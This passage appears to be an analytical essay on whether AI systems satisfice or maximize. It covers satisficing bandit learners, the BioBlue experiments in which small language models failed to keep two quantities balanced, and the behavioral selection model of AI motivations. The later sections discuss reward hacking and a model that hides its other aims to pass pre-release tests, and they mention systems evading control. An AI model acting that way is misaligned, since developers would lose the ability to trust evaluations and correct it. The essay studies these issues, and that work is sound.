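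Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyzed a learner that ranks options the same way as the satisficing rule Shinriki and colleagues later studied. An option's value is its average reward minus the aspiration level, multiplied by the number of times the learner has tried it. Suppose one option has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another 0.6 over two. With an aspiration level of 0.7, both fall short. Their values are −2.1 and −0.2, so the learner picks the one it has tried less. With a level of 0.3, both are good enough. Their values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the learner picks the one it has tried more, even though its average is lower.

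The agent explores when dissatisfied and plays safe when satisfied, which resembles the switch in the energy budget rule. But the agent responds to how little it knows about an option, whereas a bird following the rule responds to how much the food itself varies.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the agent eventually settles on options above its aspiration level, if any exist. They also argue that if the level lies halfway between the best and second-best options' chances of reward, the agent's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it plays. For a learner without this information, regret keeps growing at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tries. The agent's advantage comes from its well-placed aspiration level, as the advantage of Simon's house seller came from knowing the odds of future offers. An animal's bodily requirement would fall between the top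 two options' chances of reward only by luck.

These learners show that satisficing can work well in machines. They don't show that training selects for it, because their designers supplied the threshold.

### Language models with a target to hold

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gives reason to doubt that language models settle for enough. The study tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple tasks based on biology and economics. Each model played ten 100-step runs of each task and could see the full history of its actions and rewards.

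One task was homeostasis, keeping a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. At each step the level drifted at random, downward on average, and the model chose how much to add. It earned one point for each unit it added, but whenever the level was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of distance. Both models largely succeeded with one quantity, but with two independent quantities they often began well and then let one move further and further from its target.

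In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity close to its target throughout. From step 31, it raised the amount it added to the second quantity by five units at almost every step. At step 99, it added 325 units to the second quantity, which was already 10,657 above its target. This addition earned 325 points and lost about 110,000.

In another task, the models divided ten units per step between two totals, each with diminishing returns. From step 11 of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put every unit into the first total, which ended at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. By the end, ten more units would have earned nearly seven times as much in the second total as in the first. A hint about balance improved performance in this task but did not prevent the failures.

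Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe these failures as resembling runaway optimizers. The models did increase single quantities without limit, but they lost so much reward that they were not maximizing it. They also sometimes took too little. In a harvesting task, GPT-4o mini began cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock stood at its maximum of 20, although it could have taken 5 units every step indefinitely without shrinking the stock.

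Language models learn to continue patterns in text, and one explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest is that a model may end up continuing the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to their results. This fits all three cases better than maximizing does. Rotating through 2, 3 and 4 is such a pattern, as is adding five more each time. If this explanation is right, the failures are weak evidence about whether the models maximize or satisfice.

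The experiment also doesn't test selection directly, since the models only read these rewards as text and weren't trained on them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose to present examples instead of overall failure rates, so it is hard to judge how common each failure was. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024. Even so, the models' success with one quantity and trouble with two suggest that a model can understand a limit and still fail to keep to it over a long task.

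One proposal is to train language models on rewards that level off or fall when a quantity goes too high. Training would still maximize reward, but the best policy would be to keep every quantity in balance. A model trained this way might look like a satisficer for the same reason as a well-fed animal that stops foraging because another meal is no longer worth the danger.

Measurements of how models respond to risk are similarly hard to interpret. In a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, language models playing slot machines behaved in ways that resembled gambling addiction. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that this too may come from continuing past patterns rather than from a liking for risk.

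Models can also seem too cautious. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examines language models that search for good candidates by choosing which to test next. A common failure was staying with candidates that already looked promising and exploring too little. The paper attributes this to a lack of competence, not a preference. Giving the models an explicit estimate of the uncertainty only partly fixed the problem, and they tended to overreact to weak signals. Animals can make a similar mistake when they abandon a variable food source after early bad luck and never learn its true average yield.

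A better test of attitudes to risk would borrow from Caraco's experiments with juncos. An experimenter could offer a model the same steady and variable options throughout, change only how much it still needed, and check beforehand that it could work out the odds. If the model could do so but kept gambling when the steady option was enough, its choices would look more like a preference than a miscalculation.

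### Why the training record doesn't settle the motive

A model that behaves perfectly in training may do so for any of several motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions cause them to be strengthened. In this framework, a motivation is a pattern that favors actions it predicts will bring about some result.

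Their main example is a coding system that earns reward for passing tests and for scoring well with a second model that grades its work. One system might seek reward for its own sake. Another might care about some distant goal and seek reward only so that developers will deploy it. A third might have several narrower drives, such as passing tests and flattering the grader. If competent, all three take the actions that score best during training. Mallen stresses in a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that they may act very differently once deployed.

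Suppose training requires a yield of at least 5, and an AI system always takes a steady 6 over a gamble between 0 and 14. These choices don't establish its decision style, because at least four explanations fit them. Offering the system new choices would distinguish between the explanations.

| What drives the choice | Requirement rises to 10 | A steady 9 becomes available, requirement still 5 |
|---|---|---|
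| Passing as often as possible | Gamble | Either steady option |
| Robust satisficing | No preference | The 9 |
| Dislike of variable results | The 6 | Either steady option |
| Habit of taking the 6 | The 6 | The 6 |

When the requirement is 10, the robust satisficer expects both original options to fall short, so both have zero robustness and it has no preference between them. It takes the 9 because a larger surplus leaves more room for error. Developers can run such tests on a trained system far more easily than biologists can on a bird, because they can copy the system and put each copy in a different situation.

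Mallen and Shlegeris allow that systems may differ in how hard they pursue a result. Some motivations might maximize it, while others might only lead to choices that produce more of it than usual. Where selection doesn't distinguish them, other influences determine which kind develops, including what the model learned from human text and how simple or fast a pattern is. For example, if developers penalize long reasoning, a system that stops at the first adequate answer can score higher than one that keeps looking for the best. This is Simon's original argument for satisficing, although the training itself still maximizes reward minus the penalty.

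Selection is also limited to variants that arise, in training as in evolution. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning some reward hacks that would have scored well, because the models never happened to try them. A model may therefore keep a satisficing habit that training would have removed if the model had ever tried a behavior that scored higher.

Developers then select again by testing trained models and deciding which to release. They might offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, and reject it if it accepts. This selects against models that seek reward above all else, but it can favor a model that aims to be released and hides its other aims. For such a model, the release decision acts as a survival threshold, because the model must look good enough to pass but may gain nothing from a higher score.

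Some motives might have a natural stopping point. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to human hunger, a drive that selection produced and people today can satisfy fairly cheaply. It argues that an AI system's unintended preferences needn't be dangerous if satisfying them takes few resources, and that developers should satisfy them so that the system has less reason to evade control. Selection can produce a drive that switches off, as hunger shows, but hunger switches off partly because overeating is harmful, and a training reward that always rises with the score includes no penalty for excess.

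*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out the AI system's own reflection, which may be the main influence on its motivations. It also predicts that motivations will change during use as systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another, in a process like human cultural evolution. A system that took the steady 6 throughout its training could then adopt a different attitude to risk without further training.
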